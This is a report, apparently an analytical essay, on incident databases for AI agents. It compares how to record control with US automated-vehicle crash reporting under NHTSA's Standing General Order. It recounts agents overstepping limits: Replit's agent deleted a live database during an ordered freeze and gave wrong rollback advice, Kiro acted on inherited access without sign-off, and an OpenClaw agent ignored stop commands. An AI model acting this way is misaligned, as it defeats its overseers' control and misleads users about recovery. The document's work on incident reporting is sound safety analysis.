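# Recording who was in control when an AI agent causes harm: lessons from crash reporting for AI incident databases

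## Why incident records need to say who was in control

An AI incident database collects reports of harm involving AI systems so that developers, regulators and researchers can find patterns and prevent repeats. Many entries concern systems that produced text for people to read, such as a false news summary. A growing number concern AI agents, which run code, spend money and send messages themselves. For those entries, it matters whether a person or the agent was in control when the harm occurred. Road-safety regulators have collected this information about automated cars for years, with mixed results.

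In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and then told him that he could not roll the deletion back. Fortune (2025), whose account rests largely on Lemkin's own posts, reported that he did recover the data. However, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to "permanent data loss".

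To prevent a repeat, an engineer at another firm who reads about the case needs to know whether anyone approved the command, how many commands the agent had run since Lemkin's last message, and whether the freeze was a lock in the software or a sentence typed to the agent. If a person clicked "approve" without reading, the way the tool asks for approval needs work. If the freeze was only a sentence, the product needs a lock. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat the Replit freeze as a typed instruction and argue that a prohibition in a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against other requests.

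Missing facts of this kind also hinder research. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce publicly reported agent incidents. Twelve of the replications failed, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.

### Agents, incidents and schemas

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts toward a goal, over several steps, with limited human input. The field has no agreed definition, as the AI company Anthropic acknowledges in its study of agent use, but most definitions share these parts. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) emphasize the goal in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts in security and AI. In their account, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps. How limited the human input is varies by degree. Wang and colleagues compare systems by how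 much work each does between one point of human involvement and the next, rather than sorting them into agents and non-agents.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's definition of an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act require actual harm. The wider definition seems better for studying control, because a near miss is often a case in which somebody took back control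 in time. A database that excludes near misses loses most of its examples of successful handoffs. A handoff is any transfer of control between a person and a system, or between systems, including approvals, overrides and delegation.

An incident schema is the fixed set of fields, allowed values and coding rules that people use to record each incident. One field could be "Who approved the last action?", and its allowed values might be "a person", "an automated check", "nobody" and "unknown". A coding rule would specify what to enter when a person approved a general plan an hour earlier but never saw the command that did the damage. Without that rule, two careful coders will fill in the field differently.

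Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public repositories, neither of which records how autonomously the agent was running, and coded this from the linked news reports. That one extra field revealed a large difference between two kinds of failure. High autonomy was involved in 54 of the 60 incidents in which a problem became visible too late for anyone to stop it, but in only 5 of the 54 in which users became unhealthily dependent on a system. These counts reflect what reached the press, so they are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. Autonomy was coded only as low or high because the reports rarely documented anything finer.

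### Control, cause, fault and liability

The editors of the AI Incident Database, which files The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) among its reports on the Lemkin case, gave their entry a title in which the agent "Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze, Leading to Loss". That is a fair headline, but it runs several claims together. "Executed" is about control, "unauthorized" comes close to a finding of fault, and "leading to" asserts a cause. A record that people want to count and compare has to take such claims apart:

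- Control: whose decision took effect at a given moment? That person or system is the controller.
- Cause: what would have prevented the harm, or reduced it, had it been different? There are usually several answers.
- Fault: who fell short of what they should have done? This needs a standard of conduct to judge against.
- Legal liability: who must compensate or answer for the harm under the law of a particular place?

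In the Replit case, on Lemkin's account, the agent was in control when the database was deleted, since its command took effect against his order. The causes go back further. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain that includes design choices, the circumstances of use and the agent's errors. One design choice stands out here, the lack of an automatic separation between development and production databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible", and announced that the two would be separated automatically. The agent's explanation that it had panicked at empty query results is weak evidence, because the agent also gave wrong advice about recovery.

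Fault is more open to argument. Masad's statement comes close to accepting it for the company. Someone else might assign part of the fault to Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback, because Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature, as The Stack pointed out. Liability would depend on the contract, the governing law and any loss that remained after the data were restored. The fact that the agent issued the command does not establish who was at fault or who is liable.

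A person can also be in control when an agent helped cause the harm. Pustozerova and colleagues imagine an agent that writes code exposing private data, and a person who presses "approve" and deploys it. The person is the controller because their decision put the code into effect, but the agent's code is plainly among the causes. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to hesitate before blaming the person. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing such requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their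 own code. Even so, if most people would have approved the command, the fact that a person approved it establishes who was in control but is a poor basis for blame.

There is also a practical reason for the separation. Companies hold most of the evidence, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting. Fear of blame presumably has the same effect. If "agent in control" looks like an admission of fault, a company's lawyers will prefer "unknown". Pustozerova and colleagues also cite the EU's rules on aviation occurrences as a sign that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. A control attribution, meaning a recorded finding of who or what was in control, should therefore not imply any judgment about cause, fault or liability.

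A control entry on its own misleads because it identifies whoever acted last and leaves out the people who decided what the agent could reach. This omission is a reason to record the configuration and the earlier handoffs next to the controller's name. Wang and colleagues make a related point: when harm depends on what a person could see, stop or undo, part of the responsibility lies with whoever configured the deployment.

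### Why agents make the question hard

Whoever deploys an agent decides which tools it can use and which actions need a person's consent, so the same model can work under close supervision in one office and unsupervised in another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31. If it had been configured only to report back, the same request would have produced a list.

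Permitted autonomy is what the configuration allowed the agent to do without asking a person. Effective autonomy is what the agent did without a person's review during the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to include both because they can differ. In a case that Wang and colleagues describe, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. Two people were supposed to sign off on production changes, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and made the change without anyone's approval. An investigator who looked only at the account name might have concluded that the engineer made the change, which is why Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the identity behind each tool call.

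The product's name also doesn't show who was in control. Early in 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. A record that lists only "Claude Code, default settings" would therefore indicate human review for an incident in July 2026, but usually review by a model for one in September.

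Control can also shift in the middle of a task, sometimes with a single click. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes an approval request with an option that both approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Approving a plan also changes the mode. A person who approves one command or plan this way also hands over many later decisions. The software can also return control to the person without being asked, by going back to manual approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

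Agents also work for stretches without human input. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, the median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. But the length of a stretch is a poor guide to what an agent can do in it. Wang and colleagues cite an agent in the coding tool Cursor that deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds.

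Noticing the problem does not restore control either. A director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software delete her email and sent repeated stop commands from her phone. The commands had no effect, and the agent had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer. Under the definition above, the agent remained the controller until she ended the process by hand, because her decision to stop it had no effect before then.

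### How far the comparison with cars goes

Crash reporting distinguishes two kinds of automation, using levels defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. A Level 2 advanced driver assistance system (Level 2 ADAS) steers and controls speed, but the human driver must keep supervising. An automated driving system (ADS), at Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task within set conditions. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) reported that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used both categories in its Standing General Order (SGO), which requires named companies to report certain crashes.

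Driver-assistance systems resemble AI agents closely enough that Wang and colleagues include a fatal Tesla crash among their incidents. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time, the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The driver was supposed to be supervising, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment were supposed to be reading.

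Cars also switch between human and automated driving shortly before a collision, so the SGO covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, according to Mondaq's 2025 summary. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is addressed to manufacturers and operators, and NHTSA calls the resulting crash reports a primary source of information about potential defects. Much of the evidence therefore comes from companies whose products may be defective. Agent developers are in the same position because they hold the logs. NHTSA found that companies had misclassified even their own equipment, reporting Level 2 systems as ADS and the reverse.

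The comparison with cars is limited because more parties can control an AI agent's task. A car has a driver, automation and occasionally a remote operator. An agent's task may involve the user, the agent, other agents it starts, an automated check, an employee whose account it uses and an outsider who has planted instructions in a web page. Pustozerova and colleagues add that harm can arise from the way components interact even when each one works as intended. If the control field accepts only one name, reporters will sometimes have to give a false answer.

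Harm from an AI agent is also harder to locate than a collision, which happens at one place and one moment. An agent in Lovable, a tool that builds websites, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. That could count as one incident or more than 170, and it could have begun when the agent wrote the code, when somebody published it or when the first record leaked. Sidhu and colleagues list both how to count incidents and how to set their boundaries as open problems.

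A record of the 30 seconds before the leak would not show how the faulty code came to be written. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it unclear how much activity before and after an incident needs logging. They note that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for six months, and that an attack that builds up slowly may go unrecognised for longer than that.

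## How crash records code whether a person or a machine was driving

In the United States, police officers write reports on serious crashes of every kind, and companies that make or run automated vehicles file separate reports with regulators. Officers can see the scene, but the companies are more likely to have the car's data.

### What a police officer can record

Each state designs its own police crash form. The Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC), a voluntary national guideline, recommends a common set of fields and values so that researchers can compare crashes across states. Its fifth edition, from 2017, included three entries on automation for each vehicle:

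- Automation in the vehicle: yes, no or unknown.
- Level of automation in the vehicle: 0 (none), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial), 3 (conditional), 4 (high), 5 (full) or unknown.
- Level engaged at the time of the crash: the same scale.

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), NHTSA's national file of fatal crashes, also records whether automation was present, its level, and the level engaged. Analysts fill in these entries from police reports and other state documents, so they can rarely be better than what the officer wrote. FARS separates "not reported" from "reported as unknown", which is useful because an officer who investigated and could not tell has given more information than one who left the box empty.

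The level numbers come from SAE. As NHTSA summarizes them, a Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, but not both. The three ADS levels differ in how much they rely on a person. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system can drive without this person under set conditions, and a Level 5 system can do so under all conditions.

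An automation level describes what a feature is designed to do, not who was in control at a given moment. With Level 2 engaged, a car could steer into a barrier while the driver looked at a phone, or the driver could wrench the wheel and hit the barrier. The car controlled the steering in the first crash and the driver did in the second, but both could get the same code. People could also disagree about whether a system that shut off two seconds before impact was engaged "at the time of the crash."

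A police officer can easily recognize a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, but a private car with Level 2 ADAS can look identical to one without it, since the feature is optional on many models. Telling whether the system was on is much harder than telling whether the car had one, because nothing visible remains once the car has stopped. The officer can ask the driver, who may be injured, confused about what the car was doing, or keen to blame it. The officer can also ask the manufacturer, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the reports it receives from companies, warns that many Level 2 systems have a limited ability to record whether they were engaged. I would trust a police entry on engagement only where the report states what the entry is based on.

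### California's two boxes

For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report their collisions on Form OL 316. The company ticked either "autonomous mode" or "conventional mode" and described the collision in prose.

Companies could usually tell from their logs which mode the vehicle was in, which is a big improvement on asking a shaken driver. But the form's two boxes work only if the same party stays in control throughout. Suppose a test driver sees a truck drifting into the lane, grabs the wheel and hits the truck one second later. "Conventional mode" is correct for the moment of impact, but anyone counting ticks would take this for ordinary human driving. Ticking "Autonomous mode" instead would hide that a person made the last decision. Only the written description could show that the machine was driving until the driver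 took over a second before the crash.

California's collision report no longer has the mode box. Since April 28, 2026, collision reports have had to align with the June 2025 version of the SGO, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025) has separate columns for the type of driver or operator, the automation system engaged and the engagement status, and it refers companies to NHTSA's dictionary for definitions.

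California also collects reports of some handoffs that do not end in a crash. Companies that have deployed Level 3 vehicles must report each time a "fallback-ready user" took over because of a system failure that affected the driving. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this user as a person in the driver's seat who can operate the vehicle and is receptive to a request to intervene. Unlike crash reports alone, these reports could show how often takeovers succeed.

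The duty to report takeovers covers only those that respond to a system failure, so a takeover may not count if the driver intervenes because the car is following another vehicle too closely. For privately owned cars, the California DMV also lets the manufacturer leave out the date, time, location and vehicle number. Without those details, outsiders have no reliable way to match a takeover to a crash.

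### Who must report to NHTSA, and when

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice seeking to renew the approval for collecting these reports, puts the number of companies named in the SGO at 106. They include vehicle manufacturers, makers of automation equipment and operators of ADS vehicles. Car owners and independent dealers have no duty to report. Under the version in force since June 16, 2025, a company works through these steps:

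1. It learns of a crash involving a vehicle that it made or equipped, or an ADS vehicle that it operates. A news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint is enough, even if the company has not verified it.
2. It checks that the crash happened on a publicly accessible US road. The company's vehicle need not have hit anything. If it braked suddenly and allegedly caused two other cars to collide, that counts.
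3. It checks whether the ADS or Level 2 ADAS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended.
4. It looks at the outcome. A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user means a report within five calendar days. For an ADS vehicle, so does a crash after which any vehicle needed towing.
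5. If an ADS crash caused only lesser property damage, the company may owe a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month. This applies if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the ADS vehicle struck another vehicle or object. Level 2 crashes with only property damage need no report.

The reporting rules are stricter for ADS because the system does the whole driving task. That is a sensible way to decide which crashes to examine, but it makes raw crash counts a poor way to compare ADS with Level 2 systems, because a crash that only scrapes a bumper can be recorded for ADS but not for Level 2.

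Reporting deadlines used to be shorter. Under NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), a company had to report a serious crash within one day and send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave companies five days to report crashes that involved only a tow-away or an air bag deployment, and kept the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes. The 2025 amendment ended the one-day report and stopped treating towing as a reason to report a Level 2 car's crash.

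NHTSA refused to add a verification step in 2026, partly on the grounds that quick reports arrive while the evidence is fresh. But a company may then have to file before it knows whether the automation was on. If it later learns something materially new about a crash covered by a five-day report, the order requires it to revise the report by the 15th of the next month. NHTSA expects updates for about 9% of Level 2 crashes and 4% of ADS crashes.

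The duty to update covers nine fields, including engagement status, source and narrative, but not the type of system engaged or the type of driver. A company that later discovers a remote employee was involved would therefore have to update its report only if this changed one of the nine fields, most likely the narrative. Companies have no duty to update reports filed on the monthly track, although they are supposed to tell NHTSA about errors.

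### The fields that bear on control

*Incident Report Form*, the guide to the SGO's original form, defines most of the relevant fields. Engagement status is a later addition.

| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Automation system engaged | ADAS, ADS, or unknown with an explanation in the narrative |
| Engagement status | Whether the automation was on |
| Driver or operator type | Consumer; in-vehicle (commercial or test); remote (commercial or test); in-vehicle and remote (commercial or test); none; other; unknown |
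| Within operating conditions | Yes, no or unknown |
| Source | How the company first heard of the crash: complaint or claim, data sent by the car, field report, police, testing, media or other |
| Narrative | Free text on events before, during and after the crash |

The driver or operator field records who had a role, but not what they did. A "remote" operator is someone outside the car who is capable of driving it, taking over or giving assistance. The entry is the same whether that person was steering the car when it crashed or only watching a screen. The values also combine two separate facts, whom the person was working for and where they were. A private owner in the driver's seat is a "consumer". If an employee of the manufacturer was also helping remotely, no listed value fits, because the one for combined operators covers only commercial and test operators. The company would have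 to choose "other" and explain.

The entry on operating conditions covers the system's operational design domain, the places, weather, times of day and other conditions for which it was designed. This is the closest the SGO comes to recording permitted autonomy. Switching a system on outside those conditions points to a different problem from a failure within them. But the field allows only one answer for the whole period before the crash, so if a car left its approved area ten seconds before impact, the report also needs a narrative.

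The source field records only how the company first found out about the crash, though it is easy to misread as the evidence for the other entries. If a customer phones and the company then downloads the car's data, the source is still a complaint. Another field lists the available data, such as video, a police report or the car's event recorder, but it does not show whether anyone used that data to decide if the automation was on.

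Under the original guide, the company uses the narrative to list every automated feature engaged before the crash and to describe any that disengaged. The narrative is the only place on the original form to record the order in which control changed hands. It is also one of three entries that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the name or version of the automation and the answer on operating conditions. The company must bracket the passages it wants withheld and justify the request. If those passages describe the handoff, the public file may contain no account of it.

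### What counts as "engaged"

The 2021 order used the word "engaged" without defining it. The August 2021 amendment, which was meant to move reporting from a PDF form to a website, did not add a definition. A company therefore had no definition in the order to consult if, for example, a driver pressed the button and the system did not start.

In 2023, NHTSA added a definition of "engaged" to its Standing General Order. Under this definition, a driver's attempt to switch on the automation counts, "even if the attempt is rejected, aborted, or underway", as long as it falls within the reporting period, which runs from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ends. The 2025 amendment kept this wording. A law-firm summary by Walters and Watkins (2023), *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, called the definition "revised", although the August 2021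 order contained none. The summary also said the amendment formalized some things already required in practice, so companies may have been following an unwritten version of the definition.

The definition works well for deciding which crashes to report. A driver might press the button, miss the warning that the system has not started, and take both hands off the wheel. The automation never controlled the car, but the crash happened because the driver thought it did. A regulator looking for defects in the button, the warning or the display needs to know about that crash.

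The definition of "engaged" includes attempts to engage the automation, with no separate code for attempts that fail. A crash in which the system failed to start is therefore coded as "engaged", though nobody would ordinarily use the word that way. This misstates who was in control, and anyone who counts crashes with the automation "engaged" will include some in which it did nothing. A simple fix would be to make "attempted but never active" a separate value that triggers a report just as "active" does.

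### Thirty seconds and a single value

The 30-second rule has been in the order since 2021. As the truck example above shows, its main benefit is that a crash stays in the data even if the driver or the system switches off the automation just before the collision. If only the moment of impact mattered, those crashes would drop out, and companies would have an incentive to design systems that switch off early.

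NHTSA reconsidered the 30-second period in 2026, when it asked to renew the collection, and kept it to allow for "handoff time between manual and automated control and potential mode confusion". Handoff time is the time a person needs to look up, understand the situation and take over properly. Mode confusion means that the driver is wrong about what the car is doing, like the driver whose system never started. NHTSA added that changing the period could make new reports harder to compare with old ones. It cited no measurements supporting 30 seconds in particular, and it invited more data and research while it works on making the order a permanent regulation.

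The thirty-second window is a judgment, probably a reasonable one for cars, because it is long enough to catch a late takeover and short enough that the earlier driving is usually still relevant. The rule for what companies enter once a crash qualifies is weaker. The original guide told them to select the highest-level system engaged *at any time* in the window. ADS ranks above ADAS, and there is no value for a human driving unaided. The invented sequences below show the effect of this rule.

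| What happened before impact | Automation at impact | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 ADAS was on throughout | Level 2 ADAS | ADAS |
| The driver switched Level 2 ADAS off 25 seconds before | None | ADAS |
| The driver tried to switch Level 2 ADAS on 10 seconds before, and it refused | None | ADAS, if the order's definition of "engaged" governs the field |
| ADS was on until 20 seconds before, then the driver took over with Level 2 ADAS | Level 2 ADAS | ADS |
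| The driver switched Level 2 ADAS off 31 seconds before and drove unaided | None | No report required |

The first three crashes call for different remedies, but all three get the same entry. The first might need better monitoring of the driver's attention. In the second, the driver had been at the wheel for 25 seconds, which is a long time, so the automation may have had nothing to do with the crash. The third, the failed attempt, might need a louder warning. The fourth goes into the ADS file, even though a human was supposed to be driving when the cars collided.

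The field's name on the 2021 form, "automation system engaged at the time of the incident", made this worse, because most people would take it to mean engaged at impact. NHTSA still uses similar words on its website to explain how it sorts crashes into its ADS and Level 2 charts. A reader who skips the coding rule will overestimate how often automation was driving when the crash happened. California's old boxes could mislead in the opposite direction, because a crash could be recorded as "conventional" if a person took over from the automation shortly before it.

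The 2025 amendment seems to have fixed only part of this problem. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the data dictionary issued with the June 2025 release of reports filed under the earlier rules, keeps both the highest-level rule and the list of operator types. The best evidence for the amended order is indirect. California's template, built to match it, still has columns for operator type and for the automation system engaged, and NHTSA still divides its downloads into ADS, Level 2 ADAS and a file for crashes with no system type reported. Both fields have therefore survived, and the automation system field apparently still takes a single value, whether or not the exact "highest-level" wording remains. The separate engagement status field is an improvement because a company can correct it without changing the type of system, but it still doesn't record the sequence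 of who was driving when.

Another field in the dictionary recorded whether a vehicle was equipped with an ADS. NHTSA used to sort its ADS charts by that field and now sorts them by the system engaged. The change helps anyone studying who was in control, because a car equipped with an ADS can crash while a person is driving it. But charts from 2024 and 2026 may include different crashes under the same heading.

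Neither file distinguishes among Levels 3, 4 and 5. The difference matters because a Level 3 system can require the person in the driver's seat to take over, whereas a Level 4 system cannot rely on anyone to do so. NHTSA acknowledged in 2026 that it does not collect the exact level, but said it can obtain it in a follow-up investigation. The police criteria use a more precise scale, from 0 to 5, but the officer is usually in a worse position to determine the level.

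NHTSA defends the short form as an early warning. The agency estimates that each report takes a company about two hours. The report needs only enough detail for officials to decide which crashes to examine more closely, and they can then demand the rest. I find this persuasive for a regulator with legal powers and the staff to use them, but it applies poorly to a public AI incident database, whose editors cannot order a company to produce its logs. The first report may be the only one they get, so it should record each change of control in order, with a time, instead of one value for the whole period.

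## Data-quality failures of the Standing General Order

Some errors in the SGO data come from the form, which offers no correct answer for certain crashes. Others come from the companies that fill it in, which may not know what happened or may prefer not to say. NHTSA has been open about most of these limits. When it released the first data in 2022, it warned that they could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety. The same errors also make it harder to find out how often a person or the automation was driving.

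### Crashes the company never hears about

A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. A robotaxi operator usually gets that notice from the car itself, almost at once. The maker of a private car with Level 2 ADAS may have to wait for the owner to call. Even then, the crash may go unreported if the owner doesn't mention the automation and the car kept no record of it. Companies with better telemetry (data the car sends to its maker) therefore report more crashes for the same amount of harm.

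Suppose makers A and B each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. A's cars transmit detailed data, so A detects 95% of them. B learns of 80 crashes from owners and lawyers but can establish that the automation was on in only 40 of them, so it detects 40%. Suppose also that 20 of each maker's crashes caused serious injuries, and B hears about nearly all of these because injured people sue.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
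|---|---|---|
| True crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes in the public file | 95 | 40 |
| True crashes with serious injuries | 20 | 20 |
| Serious-injury crashes in the public file | 19 | 18 |
| Serious-injury share in the public file | 20% | 45% |

A reader of the public file would wrongly conclude that A's cars crash 2.4 times as often as B's and that B's crashes are much more violent. B could have 237 crashes and its count would still be no higher than A's. If B fitted transmitters as good as A's, its count would rise from 40 to 95 with no change in how its cars drive.

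Mileage data would not solve this. If each maker's cars drove 100 million miles with the automation on, the reported rates would be 0.95 and 0.40 crashes per million miles, in the same false ratio as the reported counts. To correct the ratio, NHTSA would need each maker's detection rate, which the order doesn't require makers to report. NHTSA could estimate part of that rate by sampling police reports of air bag crashes and checking how many the maker already knew about.

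By May 2022, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), 12 companies had reported 392 Level 2 crashes, with Tesla, Honda and Subaru reporting the most. Without knowing what share of its crashes each company detects, readers can infer little from that ranking about whose system is safer. Even good telemetry can miss the worst crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cite reports that Tesla's automated system received no data after several fatal crashes because the impact had disabled the car's transmitter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

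The rule on notice also gives companies little reason to look for crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system, drawing on an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Ford already had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed them to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

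Consumer Reports wants to require any company that has the technology to monitor its cars to find and report crashes. In May 2026 NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source. This doesn't address the complaint, which is about information that a company could collect but doesn't. The present rule doesn't require a maker to improve its monitoring, and a maker that does so gets a longer public crash record.

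### Late reports from Tesla and a false one from Cruise

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla on August 19, 2025 (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. At the time, companies had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. According to NHTSA's opening summary, Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

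In September 2025, NHTSA listed 123 reports in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) and asked Tesla to explain each delay. Its questions suggest that investigators suspected outages in Tesla's databases, interruptions in telemetry, and faulty communication modules in the cars. NHTSA also asked what Tesla meant by "Other: Internal Data Process Review", an entry in the field for how it had first heard of a crash. The revised request of October 2025 listed eight such "Other" entries. Tesla had been able to make up its own categories in an open text box, and NHTSA could not interpret them.

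In its September request, NHTSA also asked for crashes that customers said had happened with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on but that Tesla had not reported. In October it replaced this with narrower questions, including one about how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not confirm. The order requires a report even when the company disputes the allegation. If a manufacturer reports only what its own telemetry confirms, the driver's account of who was in control is never recorded.

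Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. If it failed to answer fully, it could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA appears to have announced no finding or penalty since, so the audit does not prove that Tesla held reports back on purpose. Whether or not it did, anyone who counted Tesla's crashes from a file downloaded before the batch arrived got too low a number.

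Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, paid penalties over its reports under the order. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports left out the dragging. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. In November 2024 it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

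Cruise's report omitted what the automation did after the first impact, which the form leaves to the narrative. So every coded field could have been correct while the report as a whole badly misled its readers.

### ADS, Level 2 or unknown

Companies reported some Level 2 ADAS crashes as ADS crashes, and some ADS crashes as Level 2. The first mistake makes it look as though a system doing the whole driving task failed, when a person was supposed to be supervising. The second implies that a driver was supervising when there may not have been one. The same number of errors distorts a smaller dataset more. The first release covered 130 ADS crashes, so 13 misfiled reports would have made up a tenth of the ADS data.

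In its first Level 2 charts, NHTSA counted a crash only if the company had answered "No" to the question "ADS Equipped?". One company left the box empty in its report of a fatal crash, so the chart of injuries showed six fatal crashes when NHTSA knew of seven. NHTSA mentioned the missing crash in a note under the chart. It now sorts crashes by the system engaged and says it is working with companies to correct the old mistakes.

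NHTSA still leaves a report out of its charts if the latest entry for the system engaged is "Unknown, see Narrative". Crashes with no reported system type go into a separate download called "Other", so anyone who opens only the ADS and Level 2 files will miss them. Unknowns should be most common among makers whose cars record little, so the charts probably overrepresent companies with good data.

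Missing data on injury severity makes the share of serious crashes very uncertain. In the 2022 summary, companies reported severity for only 98 of the 392 Level 2 crashes, and 11 of those 98 involved a death or serious injury. That is 11% of the known cases, but the share of all 392 could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 294 crashes was that serious, to 78%, if all of them were. Part of the reason for the missing data is that companies learn about crashes from different sources, each of which leaves out different information. Telemetry can show that an air bag went off and whether the automation was on, but often not whether anyone was hurt. An owner who calls can describe the injuries but may not mention the automation.

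### One crash, several reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has examined the ADS file in detail. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), began with 1,692 records of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. These described only 977 incidents, so counting each record as a separate incident would have given a total 73% too high.

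The data contain more rows than crashes, partly because each update to a report appears as a new row. The other extra rows came from companies with overlapping reporting duties. General Motors filed its own copy of every Cruise report because the order named both companies. Transdev, the contractor that handles Waymo's test drivers, duplicated Waymo's reports on supervised driving. A raw count of rows therefore roughly doubles Cruise's crashes. It also inflates Waymo's supervised crashes relative to its driverless ones, in which Transdev had no part. This seriously biases comparisons of crashes with and without a person in the driver's seat.

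NHTSA publishes a "Same Incident ID" to link reports of the same crash, and it works well for ADS crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, applied it to filings up to August 2026 and found only five duplicate pairs left among 2,668 incidents. NHTSA warns that the ID can be missing or wrong when other fields, such as the vehicle number, are missing or wrong.

Since June 2025, only one company has had to report each crash unless another has materially different information. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. The change makes crashes easier to count, but it weakens one of the few outside checks on a company's report, which was a second company's account of the same crash. Each company now judges for itself whether its information is different enough to file.

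### How far to trust "engaged"

Companies must update some fields of an unverified report when they receive new information, but they have no duty to seek it out. An entry on whether the driving automation was engaged can therefore be based on a single phone call and never be updated.

Teoh and colleagues read the narratives of their 977 incidents. In 107 of them (11%), a person had been driving for longer than a last-moment attempt to avoid the crash would take. 88 incidents happened off public roads, and 76 were events such as a car running over small debris, not crashes. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups, so the researchers excluded 239 in total, about a quarter.

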